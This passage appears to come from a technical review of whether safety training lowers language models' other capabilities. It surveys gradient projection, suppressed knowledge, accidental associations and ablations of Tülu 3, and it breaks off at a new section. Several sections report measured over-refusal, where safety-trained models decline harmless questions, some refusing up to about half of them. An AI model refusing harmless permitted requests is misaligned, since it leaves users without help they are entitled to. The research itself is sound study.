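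Imagine a model with only two weights. Its mathematics error rises with the first weight and doesn't depend on the second, so the mathematics gradient is $(1, 0)$. The safety gradient is $(-3, 4)$. With a step size of 0.1, safety training changes the weights by $(0.3, -0.4)$. For a small step, the change in each error is approximately its gradient multiplied by the step, weight by weight, and added up (the dot product):

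$$\text{safety: } (-3)(0.3) + (4)(-0.4) = -2.5$$

$$\text{mathematics: } (1)(0.3) + (0)(-0.4) = +0.3$$

The model has become safer and slightly worse at mathematics. To avoid the loss in mathematics, the developer can remove the part of the safety gradient that lies along the mathematics gradient, which leaves $(0, 4)$. The step is then $(0, -0.4)$, which leaves mathematics unchanged and still lowers the safety error by 1.6, though the model learns safety more slowly. If the safety gradient had been $(-3, 0)$, nothing would have remained after the removal, and every small step towards safety would have harmed mathematics. People who think the safety tax is unavoidable are in effect predicting something like this second case. A real model has billions of weights, so there are many more directions that could improve safety without harming a given skill.

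Sun and colleagues applied this remedy while training their Qwen and Llama models on safety data. Every few steps, they calculated gradients on small samples of general data, one sample for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. They converted these into perpendicular directions of length one, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and replaced the safety gradient $g$ with

$$\tilde{g} = g - (g \cdot u_1)\,u_1 - (g \cdot u_2)\,u_2$$

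This method, called orthogonal gradient projection, removes any overlap, including overlap that would have improved the skill. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which protects safety while a model learns a user's task, corrects the gradient only when the dot product is negative.

Averaging the general tests and the safety tests separately shows what projection preserved.

| Model and training | Six general tests | Four safety tests |
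|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO on safety data | 51.8 | 88.4 |
| Qwen, the same with projection | 55.0 | 87.8 |
| Llama, original | 49.3 | 62.7 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO on safety data | 43.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama, the same with projection | 47.9 | 80.0 |

Projection prevented a little under two-thirds of the loss in Qwen and about three-quarters in Llama, with almost no change in average safety. Much of the benefit was on a test of following precise instructions, where Qwen's score fell from 64.3 to 51.9 without projection but only to 64.0 with it. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen scored lower with projection (70.6) than without it (72.1).

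These results are fairly good evidence that safety gradients overlap with those of other skills, since removing two random directions from a space with billions of dimensions would have made almost no difference. The protection was also selective. After DPO, Qwen answered 1.6% of short factual questions correctly, down from 3.3%. Protecting the truthfulness direction alone brought this back to 3.2%, while protecting the helpfulness direction alone brought it only to 1.9%. A method that worked simply by limiting how much the whole model changed would probably not produce that difference.

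It is less clear that the overlap has anything to do with safety. Sun and colleagues did not test whether gradients from harmless text overlap with the same directions just as much. Shenfeld and colleagues studied a small network that was only learning about digits, and the training steps that changed its outputs most also tended to move it in directions that increase forgetting. This kind of conflict could simply be how drift harms other skills. To show a conflict with safety, researchers would need to find more overlap when training on refusals than when training on harmless text that moves the model equally far.

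*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that safety and task gradients had a negative dot product in a large fraction of training steps. But two unrelated gradients would have a negative dot product about half the time by chance, so the size of the dot product matters more than how often it is negative.

### Suppression

A low score doesn't show whether a model has lost a skill or only stopped using it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes performance on a task as roughly the sum of "task alignment" (the model's ability to apply what it knows to the task) and "underlying knowledge". Training can reduce task alignment while leaving the underlying knowledge intact.

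Safety training could lower other skills because whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few words of its response. Fu and colleagues used 500 harmful requests to compare a small Qwen model, word by word, with a copy told to be safe. The two differed most within the first ten words or word pieces and much less after the thirtieth. Many of the largest differences were at openings such as "Sure" and "Here". If a model learns to avoid these openings too widely, it may decline a chemistry question that it could have answered well.

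Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how training can hide knowledge without erasing it. They taught OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, new facts about invented people and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts collapsed, then partly recovered as training continued, although the model never saw them again. They argue that learning the new facts at first pushes the model's internal representations of all facts in a common direction, towards the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so the model can recall them again when the push is removed. They attribute the lasting loss to a slower drift that differs for each fact.

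Palit and colleagues tested this by removing the strongest single direction from the change to each weight matrix. The model then recalled most of the hidden facts again, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit worked even after training on real products and their makers, where recall had not recovered by itself. Refusals may be a good candidate for the same process, since many of them begin alike, but the study covered only facts.

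Their training data also contained no safety examples. If a lost skill comes back, it was hidden, but something other than safety training may have hidden it. Even refusals can increase without safety data. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on ordinary knowledge or reasoning data raised one model's refusals of harmless prompts from 2.8% to 15.6%.

The simplest test for suppression is to rescore the refusals. If a model declines a share $d$ of the questions and answers a share $a$ of the others correctly, its score is

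$$\text{score} = (1 - d) \times a$$

Suppose safety training lowers a model's mathematics score from 70% to 63%. If the model now declines 10% of the questions and still gets 70% of the others right, refusals explain the whole loss. If it declines none, it has become worse at solving the problems. A model that declines mainly hard questions will have a misleadingly high score on the rest, so it is fairer to compare the model before and after safety training on questions answered both times, or to repeat the declined questions in a form that requires a choice. Declining to answer could also lower scores on the factual test used by Sun and colleagues, since a model that says "I don't know" more often will give fewer correct answers even if its knowledge is unchanged.

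### Accidental association

Developers assemble post-training data from many collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. The prompts in a collection often share features unrelated to that behaviour, and a model can learn to respond to those features. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this *Chunky Post-Training*. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, its response was that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The model could do the sum, but something about the question had triggered a learned tendency to contradict people.

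The training data for Tülu 3 is public, so Murray and colleagues could trace some of the model's odd habits to their sources. For example, the model sometimes writes code when a user asks an ordinary question in formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of these uses come from a single set of coding problems.

Habits that a model learns from the format of its training data can lower its test scores. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for very short answers, without changing the questions' content. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, barely changed. Training on short refusals might similarly teach a model to cut its reasoning short. The lower scores would then look like an effect of safety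 itself, although longer refusals could prevent them.

Safety data can produce associations of this kind. Tülu 3's safety and non-compliance data includes about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent. The model learned to reject true claims of the same form as well. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these examples, or added questions about true inventions, the false denials became less common. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in the data because they changed the suspected cause directly.

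*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes an even more direct test. The researchers took 256 harmful requests and chose five words common in such requests: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". For each word, they trained a version of the model on responses that included an explicit statement of refusal only when the request contained that word. Each version became less likely to answer harmless questions containing its own word, but changed little on the others. The "kill" version, for example, might refuse to explain how to kill a stuck computer program.

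### Predictions that separate the explanations

Three experiments can help tell the explanations apart. Developers can replace the safety examples with harmless control data, use on-policy data for the safety training, or rescore the refusals. For each explanation, the table gives the result to expect if that explanation accounts for the whole loss.

| Explanation | Train on control data instead | Use on-policy safety data | Rescore refusals |
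|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Similar loss, if the control data moves the model equally far | Loss mostly disappears | Little change |
| Conflict | Little or no loss | Some loss remains at equal safety | Little change |
| Suppression | Little or no loss | Loss remains if the model is just as cautious | Loss mostly disappears |
| Accidental association | Loss remains only if the control data has the same misleading feature | Loss remains if the feature is in the prompts | Loss disappears only where the learned habit is refusing |

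The control data should match the safety data in how much drift it causes, as well as in number of examples, length and style. Harmless text may be more familiar to the model, in which case it would cause less drift, and the safety content could be wrongly blamed for the difference in skills. Developers should measure the KL divergence in both runs and, if necessary, choose less familiar control text until the two are similar.

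With on-policy data, the model writes the responses itself, but the prompts usually stay the same. If "kill" appears only in prompts that call for a refusal, the model can learn to associate the word with refusing just as well from its own refusals. It would be less likely to pick up an outside writer's habits, such as very short answers. The best test for an accidental association is to change the suspected feature in the test questions while keeping their meaning, as Murray and colleagues did with the layout of their logic questions. Under the other explanations, there is no reason to expect a harmless change of layout to restore the score.

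A single model can have several of these problems at once. It might refuse some chemistry questions, reason less well about others because of drift, and give short answers to any question with a particular layout. Each experiment would then recover part of the loss. Rescoring is the natural first step because it needs no new training and shows how much of the loss is left to investigate with the other two experiments.

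## Experiments that add safety training to a finished model

Anyone with a few powerful graphics chips can download an open model, train it on refusals and compare its test scores before and after. Researchers often do this with reasoning models. Training a model to reason often makes it less safe, so developers have a practical reason to add safety training afterwards.

### The experiment that named the safety tax

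In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on long worked solutions. That training had raised average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 40.8% to 63.4%. It had also raised the share of harmful answers, measured on 1,000 harmful questions, from 16.7% to 60.4%.

Huang and colleagues then trained the model separately on two sets of 1,000 safety examples, going through each set five times. In DirectRefusal, which they assembled themselves, the reasoning before every refusal is just "I should not answer this question!" The other set was a sample of the data from *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where the model reasons at length before it refuses. In one example, a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations, and the reasoning covers why the user might want them, what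 the law says and whose lives a leak could endanger. Training took about 10 minutes on eight chips with the short refusals and 15 minutes with the long ones.

The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students, GPQA Diamond is a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, and MATH-500 is a set of school and competition mathematics problems.

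| Model | AIME (of 30) | GPQA Diamond (of 198) | MATH-500 (of 500) | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 5 | 80 | 326 | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Before safety training | 12 | 116 | 458 | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short, fixed refusals | 4 | 70 | 244 | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After long, reasoned refusals | 9 | 102 | 437 | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The loss from training on short refusals is far too large to be chance. The model got 214 more MATH-500 problems wrong and ended up below the Qwen assistant it came from. The loss from training on long refusals is less certain. The average gives each test equal weight, so three AIME questions account for nearly half of the 7-point fall. The model also got 14 and 21 fewer questions right on the two larger tests, which is better evidence of a loss, although Huang and colleagues report no repeat runs.

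Huang and colleagues also tried two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen assistant, a DeepSeek model and LIMO, testing their capability only on GPQA. Both lost about 15 points with the short refusals. With the long ones, the DeepSeek model answered only two fewer questions correctly. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because the SafeChain text came from a larger DeepSeek model and resembled text the smaller one had already been trained on. LIMO answered 16 fewer correctly without becoming any safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

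Jiang and colleagues had reported the opposite. When they trained two reasoning models on SafeChain, the models became safer and kept their performance on six mathematics and coding tests. SafeChain has about 40,000 examples, including harmless requests with helpful answers, whereas Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 harmful requests. The harmless examples could have helped preserve the models' usual way of reasoning.

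Neither team trained a model on control data. DirectRefusal shows the model the same six words of reasoning 5,000 times, which might teach it to reason briefly about everything. Researchers could check this by training instead on 1,000 easy, harmless questions, with the words "I know the answer to this one!" before each answer. If the model again got 200 fewer MATH-500 questions right, the refusals in the training data would not be the cause. Huang and colleagues also do not report how many mathematics problems the model declined to answer, so some of the lost points may be refusals.

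### The same refusals in the model's own words

Huang later joined a team led by Xie that looked for the cause in the wording of the examples. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie and colleagues worked mainly with s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the first model. They had it rewrite the reasoning and refusal in each safety example in its own words. If a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they kept the original. They then trained the model on either the original or the rewritten examples, with the same settings.

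The researchers used three safety training sets, DirectRefusal, R1-ACT and STAR-1, each with about 1,000 examples. The reasoning in R1-ACT always follows the same three steps, while the reasoning in STAR-1 applies written safety policies to each request. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests.

| Safety data | Accuracy with original wording | Accuracy after rewriting | Share of the loss recovered | Safety score, original and rewritten |
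|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 30.2 of 39.3 points (77%) | 99.5 and 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 21.2 of 36.7 points (58%) | 98.4 and 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 3.4 of 17.1 points (20%) | 98.4 and 98.1 |

Safety hardly changed, so the model did not regain accuracy simply by learning less safety. The requests and the decision to refuse were also the same in both versions, which is strong evidence that much of the loss came from the text of the examples. Xie and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar text is the main cause because it moves the model away from its usual way of writing.

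Rewriting may have protected the model by making the reasoning more varied or longer, whether or not the text was familiar. In the table, rewriting helped most with the set that repeats one sentence, less with the set that repeats a structure, and least with the set whose reasoning was already varied. Rewriting replaces a thousand identical lines of reasoning with many different ones, which are probably longer too. Even after rewriting, the model scored 9 to 16 points lower than it originally had.

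Some of the lost points may also have little to do with reasoning ability. Xie and colleagues cut off every answer at 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a tight limit for models that reason at length. They also report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, scored only 19.2% on MATH-500, while Qwen's developers reported 75.5% on the full MATH test from which those problems come. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, two of the safety-trained models scored 4.3% and 7.6%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so these models must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

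The models may also have refused some of the mathematics problems. Xie and colleagues found little overlap in wording between the safety-trained model's answers to MATH-500 problems and the original model's, which they attribute to the safety-trained model's tendency to repeat refusal phrases from its training. They do not say how many problems it refused. The model trained on DirectRefusal answered only half of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

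Comparing the two papers shows how unstable these measurements are. Both report results for s1.1-32B trained on DirectRefusal for five epochs (passes through the data) at the same learning rate. Before safety training, the model's MATH-500 scores were almost the same in both papers (91.6% and 92.6%). Afterwards, Huang and colleagues measured 48.8% and Xie and colleagues measured 74.4%, a difference of 128 questions. The same recipe appears to lower the score by 43 points in one paper and 18 in the other, though the test settings may explain some of this gap.

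Xie and colleagues also varied the number of examples. Accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 original DirectRefusal examples to 16.4% with 600. But 10 examples were enough to raise the safety score from 38.3 to 89.3, and 10 from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2. The remaining 990 examples therefore added little safety and probably caused much of the accuracy loss. The small sets also had a drawback, because they contained only harmful requests. After training on 10 STAR-1 examples, the model answered just 30% of the XSTest questions.

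### Borrowed and self-written refusals

A model can also write its own refusals from scratch. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told a model that each harmful request was harmful and that it should refuse. They used a separate safety model to filter out unsafe responses, then trained the original model on the remaining responses, with the added instruction removed, and on its own answers to harmless requests. In theory, training on the safe responses a model would have written without the instruction requires the smallest shift in the model, and the responses it writes with the instruction should be fairly close to those.

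Lee and colleagues compared this method with several borrowed datasets on seven models. The table shows the change, in points, in each model's average score on four reasoning tests.

| Model | Original score | DirectRefusal | STAR-1 | SafeChain | Self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.0 | −4.3 | −3.3 | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.9 | −0.9 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +2.7 |
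| Qwen3 8B | 76.1 | +1.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 53.8 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −0.2 | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 69.2 | −1.5 | −1.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.7 | −4.7 | −3.2 | −3.6 | −0.1 |

The SafeChain column suggests that Huang's team and Jiang's team could both be right about their own models. Training on the same data barely hurt two of the three DeepSeek models but lowered the third's score by 3.6 points. Its effect on safety also varied. In one test, Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests before training on SafeChain and 39% afterwards.

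DirectRefusal lowered scores by at most 4.7 points here, compared with 31 and 39 in the earlier experiments. Lee and colleagues used smaller training steps and trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and adjusts a small set of added weights. Sometimes the drop was small because the model had learned little. The 1.5B DeepSeek model was no safer on the same test after DirectRefusal than before. But the 8B DeepSeek model's share of harmful answers fell from 54% to less than 1%, and its score dropped by only 4.7 points, although it also began to refuse half of the harmless XSTest questions.

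The gains in the table call for as much caution as the losses. Qwen3 8B improved with every dataset, mostly because its GPQA score rose by 7 to 11 points each time. Such different sets of refusals are unlikely to have all improved its knowledge of science. The original model may have been losing points for a reason other than a lack of scientific knowledge, such as the format of its answers. Most of the 3.5-point gain for the smallest DeepSeek model came from the 30 AIME questions.

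Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B on data written by each other, to test whether another model's text does harm even when the two models are similar in size. Both became worse at reasoning, and Qwen3 lost 22.6 points. That would leave it at about 42%, well below DeepSeek's 54%, so learning to reason like a weaker model would not explain the whole drop. The two models wrote their data from the same requests using the same procedure, which makes this some of the best evidence that the source of the text matters.

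The unfamiliarity of the training text doesn't by itself predict how much reasoning ability a model loses. Lee and colleagues measured how predictable each dataset was to the model before training. At each step in the STAR-1 text, Qwen3 1.7B was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between about seven equally likely words, compared with fewer than two for text it had generated itself. Yet training on STAR-1 did not lower that model's reasoning score.

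*RealSafe-R1* also reports success with familiar text. It took smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, trained them on 15,000 of DeepSeek-R1's responses, and found no loss of reasoning ability. Reasoning tests don't detect every side effect, however. Another team later found that a RealSafe-R1 model refused about 65% of harmless requests.

### How much reasoning a refusal needs

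Huang's team found that long, reasoned refusals did less damage than short ones, but their short refusals also repeated a single sentence. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) separated length from repetition more carefully in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They trained four reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and varied the reasoning that came before the refusals. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long version. GPT-4o wrote a short version and a template version that checks the request against a list of eight kinds of harm. The fourth version left the reasoning empty and used the same sentence for every refusal.

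The figures below are averages over the four models. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe response. Some of the requests used tricks to get around the model's safeguards.

| Reasoning before the refusal | Reasoning score | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.8 | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| Long | 62.7 | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Short | 63.7 | 6.8% | 6.9% |
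| Template | 64.1 | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| Empty | 56.0 | 31.5% | 4.8% |

A few sentences of reasoning worked about as well as a long deliberation. The short and template versions lowered scores by about a point on average, even though GPT-4o's text was unlike what the four models write themselves. Empty reasoning lowered scores much more for some models, by 13 points for Qwen3-14B and 19 points for the DeepSeek 32B model, but did not lower them for the DeepSeek 7B model.

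Those two large losses were in different skills. Qwen3-14B solved 43 of 166 programming problems, down from 106, while its AIME score stayed the same. The DeepSeek 32B model's score on MATH-500 dropped from 92.2% to 52.2%, while its programming score rose slightly. General damage to reasoning would probably have affected both skills in both models. Perhaps each model had learned to skip its reasoning for certain kinds of prompt. Zhang, Loye and colleagues don't test this, although it would be easy to count how often the models reasoned before answering.

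Lee and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the reasoning from refusals and kept it in harmless answers. The 8B DeepSeek model's reasoning score fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, and the model became less safe.

One weakness specific to long reasoning is that a model may reject a request to build a bomb but hesitate over whether to play the character the user asked for. Zhang, Loye and colleagues call this "weak vacillation". Their safety filter often missed it because the text itself is harmless. After other risky examples had been removed, removing these as well reduced attack success on one model from 45% to 21%.

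Their results also suggest that differences in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, explain much of the disagreement between studies. In tests on the 7B model, a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ gave the best balance, and higher rates clearly lowered reasoning scores. Huang's and Xie's teams used a rate ten times as high. At the lower rate, Zhang, Loye and colleagues increased the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000 without hurting the model's reasoning, whereas Xie's team saw accuracy collapse between 100 and 600. The models and examples differed too, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a developer whose model loses a lot of capability during safety training should probably try a lower learning rate before removing safety data.

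### Losing ability without gaining safety

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks without making it safer, which suggests that refusing is not always the cause of the loss. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected OpenAI o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three smaller assistants on them with LoRA. All three got worse at GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, and none became safer.

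Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspected that the more complicated responses were responsible. These made up about a third of the data and discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. The team then trained new copies of the model on the simple refusals alone.

| Model | GSM8K: before, all responses, simple refusals | Harmful answers: before, all responses, simple refusals |
|---|---|---|
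| Llama 3 8B | 70.4%, 62.6%, 61.5% | 12.5%, 13.9%, 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.6%, 53.0%, 55.3% | 5.0%, 21.6%, 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.1%, 87.5%, 87.7% | 5.7%, 8.3%, 4.0% |

With cleaner data, two of the three models became safer than they had been at the start, but their arithmetic did not recover. A model's GSM8K score fell by almost the same amount whether the model became more or less safe, which suggests a cause common to both sets of examples, such as the foreign text or the training settings. The learning rate was 20 times the one Lee's team used with LoRA. The team running this experiment also tried lower rates, but reports only that they did not fix the safety problem. Without control data, the experiment cannot show whether 28,000 harmless responses from o1-mini would have lowered the arithmetic scores just as much.

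### Safety first or safety last

Developers could avoid a late safety stage by training for safety first. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested safety training both before and after question-answering training on Llama 2 7B, a base model. They paired three question-answering tasks with three safety tasks: recognising toxic statements, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well after someone objects to an unsafe remark. Every task had 2,261 examples, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

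When safety training came last, the question-answering score changed by about a point or less in six of the nine pairings and fell by 7.4, 9.3 and 16.9 points in the other three. When safety training came first, the later training reduced the safety score by 18 points on average and by as much as 47. On these tasks, late safety training harmed other skills much less than late skills training harmed safety, which is a good reason for developers to leave safety training until the end.

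The size of the loss depended heavily on which safety data was paired with which test. Training on the stereotype questions lowered the score on a science test by one point and on a common-sense test by 17, even though both tests were multiple-choice and the amount of training was the same. No single figure can therefore describe the loss from that safety data. The overall pattern may not hold for other tasks, since Plaut's experiments with simulated tools showed the opposite. Neither study used ordinary refusals.

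### What reinforcement learning changes

All the training so far was SFT, but reinforcement learning should cause less drift. Lee and colleagues tried it on Qwen3 0.6B with GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The model's reasoning score rose slightly, from 45.0% to 45.7%, but it became less safe than the model trained by SFT on self-written refusals. GRPO training took 21 hours, while the SFT method took about 3, including data generation.

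*SAVeR$^2$*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues, gives a more extensive comparison. After a short SFT stage on 100 prompts, they used reinforcement learning on harmful requests and ordinary reasoning problems together. GPT-4o scored the responses to harmful requests on four criteria, including whether the reasoning recognised the danger and whether the answer agreed with the reasoning. When the safety and reasoning gradients conflicted, they removed the conflicting part of the safety gradient.

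The table shows average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge for three sizes of DeepSeek reasoning model.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 65.5 | 73.4 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO with a single safety reward | 44.2 | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| *SAVeR$^2$* | 47.4 | 64.8 | 73.8 |

Ordinary GRPO lowered scores by 1 to 4 points, only slightly less than SFT on the two smaller models, so reinforcement learning does not by itself prevent the capability loss. *SAVeR$^2$* stayed within about 1.5 points of the original scores while raising the 7B model's average safety score from 44 to 93. This is the strongest evidence so far that a late training stage can make a reasoning model much safer with little loss in its average score.

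The average still hides a loss in coding. After *SAVeR$^2$*, the 7B model solved 56 of 166 problems on one coding test, down from 66, while its results on other tests held steady or improved. When Sun, Liu and colleagues trained the model without the reasoning problems, it solved only 50, so including those problems made up some of the loss. The full loss caused by the safety data is unknown because nobody trained a model on the reasoning problems alone.

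Users may also notice that the model refuses more harmless requests. The original 7B model refused about 5% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After *SAVeR$^2$*, it refused 48%, or 22% when the training also included harmless requests of this kind. For the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, the only general test was MMLU, where the score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

Researchers have also tried to protect the model by holding its weights close to their starting values. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif and colleagues use evolution strategies, a method that calculates no gradients through the model. At each step, they make 30 slightly altered copies of the model, score each copy's responses for safety and helpfulness, and combine the alterations into a direction of change, giving more weight to those that scored well. The new weights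 are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\bigl[d - \lambda(\theta - \theta_{\text{start}})\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current weights, $d$ is that direction, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the last term pulls the weights back to where they began. With only 30 different training prompts, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model became safer and kept most of its accuracy on 200 mathematics problems. That is a small test on one model, and the team did not isolate the effect of the method by comparing it with GRPO under otherwise identical conditions.

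### From a late safety stage to a full recipe

A separate safety stage can damage a finished model, but the damage varies too much with the details of training for a single figure to describe it. In the SFT experiments on reasoning models, changes in average score ranged from a loss of 39 points to a gain of 3.5. The worst results came from training that combined near-identical refusals, large training steps and no harmless examples.

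Models might lose much less capability when developers mix safety examples into the rest of post-training. Tülu 3's SFT data contained seven or eight other examples for every safety example, so the model kept training on mathematics and coding while it learned to refuse. Huang and colleagues based their experiment on a simplified version of DeepSeek-R1's training, but their safety data contained only refusals, while DeepSeek-R1's actual final stage also included training for helpfulness and reasoning.

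The same experiments could also underestimate how much capability safety training removes. The starting models came from assistants that had probably already learned to refuse, and any ability lost at that point would lower both the "before" and "after" scores, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The earlier training may also explain why so few examples can restore safety. Lee and colleagues warn that their method relies on the model's existing safety training and may not work on a base model without it. A developer who starts from a base model would also face any capability loss from that first round of safety training, which these experiments don't measure.

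## Experiments that remove safety data from a full training mixture

Developers can measure the effect of that first round of safety training by rerunning the full recipe from the base model without the safety examples. This design, called leave-one-out ablation, compares a model trained on all the data with one trained on all but one dataset. Testing each dataset requires another full training run, so the method is expensive, and most of the evidence comes from developers who publish their data.

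### Tülu 3 without its safety data

In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues reported an ablation for the SFT stage of Tülu 3 8B, which starts from the base model Llama 3.1 8B. They removed all 111,000 safety and non-compliance examples from a mixture of 939,000 examples. In separate runs, they removed other parts of the mixture, including WildChat, a set of 100,000 real conversations between users and GPT-4.

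| Test | Full mixture | Without safety data | Without WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 62.1 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.8 | 45.5 | 45.2 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 29.3 | 29.5 | 28.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 67.9 | 68.3 | 65.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 84.5 | 85.3 |
| Programming, stricter checks (HumanEval+) | 81.4 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
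| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 61.3 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| **Average of these eleven** | 57.1 | 56.5 | 55.6 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 74.7 | 95.2 |
| **Reported average of all twelve** | 60.1 | 58.0 | 58.9 |

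The reported average fell by 2.1 points when the team removed the safety data, more than when it removed WildChat or all the mathematics data. But the safety score is one of the twelve scores in that average, and it accounts for about three-quarters of the fall. On the other eleven tests, the average fell from 57.1 to 56.5, the smallest drop among the team's four ablations. Removing the mathematics data lowered this eleven-test average by 2.1 points.

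In this experiment, the model trained with safety data averaged 57.1 and the model trained without it averaged 56.5, a small gain of 0.6 points from safety training. That is slightly larger than the 0.3 points by which the reported average varied when the team repeated the full run with other random seeds, but the model without safety data was trained only once.

In mathematics, by contrast, the model did better without the safety data, solving about 9 more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems and about 55 more of the 5,000 MATH problems. The GSM8K gain is probably chance, because the score rose by a similar 0.6 points when the team removed its synthetic "persona" data, which included 50,000 school arithmetic problems that are unlikely to have made the model worse at arithmetic. The 1.1-point gain on MATH is harder to dismiss as evidence of a safety tax, but it is a small fraction of the losses that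 Huang's and Xie's teams measured after a late safety stage.

The apparent benefits of safety data are also uncertain. Without it, scores on TruthfulQA, DROP, IFEval and the two programming tests fell by 1.3 to 1.9 points, but all five also fell without WildChat. The two datasets have little in common except their size, so part of the drop may come simply from training on about a tenth less data.

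The models in the last two columns were trained on almost the same number of examples, 828,000 and 839,000. The model with safety data but no WildChat averaged 0.9 points less than the model with WildChat but no safety data. About half of that gap comes from AlpacaEval, which rewards good conversation. Adding safety data to this mixture did not measurably lower the average score, but replacing real conversations with it would have lowered the score slightly.

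### Is safety "orthogonal"?

Lambert and colleagues used the heading "Safety is Orthogonal" to mean that the safety data changed the safety score and left most other skills roughly the same. This fairly describes the eleven averages, but "orthogonal" suggests more independence than the experiment found. Removing WildChat raised the safety score by 2.1 points, so ordinary chat data also seems to affect safety.

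Removing all three safety datasets also did not produce a model without safety training. The model still scored 74.7 on safety, while two other SFT models built on Llama 3 8B scored 43.5 and 47.8. Some of the remaining caution probably came from the GPT-4 and GPT-4o responses elsewhere in the mixture. WildChat's users did make some harmful requests, because the team deleted 5.4% of that dataset for overlapping with its safety tests. The experiment therefore measures how capability changes between moderate and high safety. It doesn't measure any capability lost in reaching 74.7, because both models would share that loss.

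Several features of the recipe could explain why safety training reduced capability so little. The safety datasets contain harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Some of the harmless requests are "contrastive" prompts, which resemble requests the model should decline but deserve an answer. Lambert and colleagues found that these helped to prevent over-refusal. They used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which worked best in the experiments of Zhang, Loye and colleagues and was a tenth of the rate that produced the largest losses. The training also started from a base model, which has no settled way of answering questions for the safety examples to disturb.

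### Smaller and larger doses

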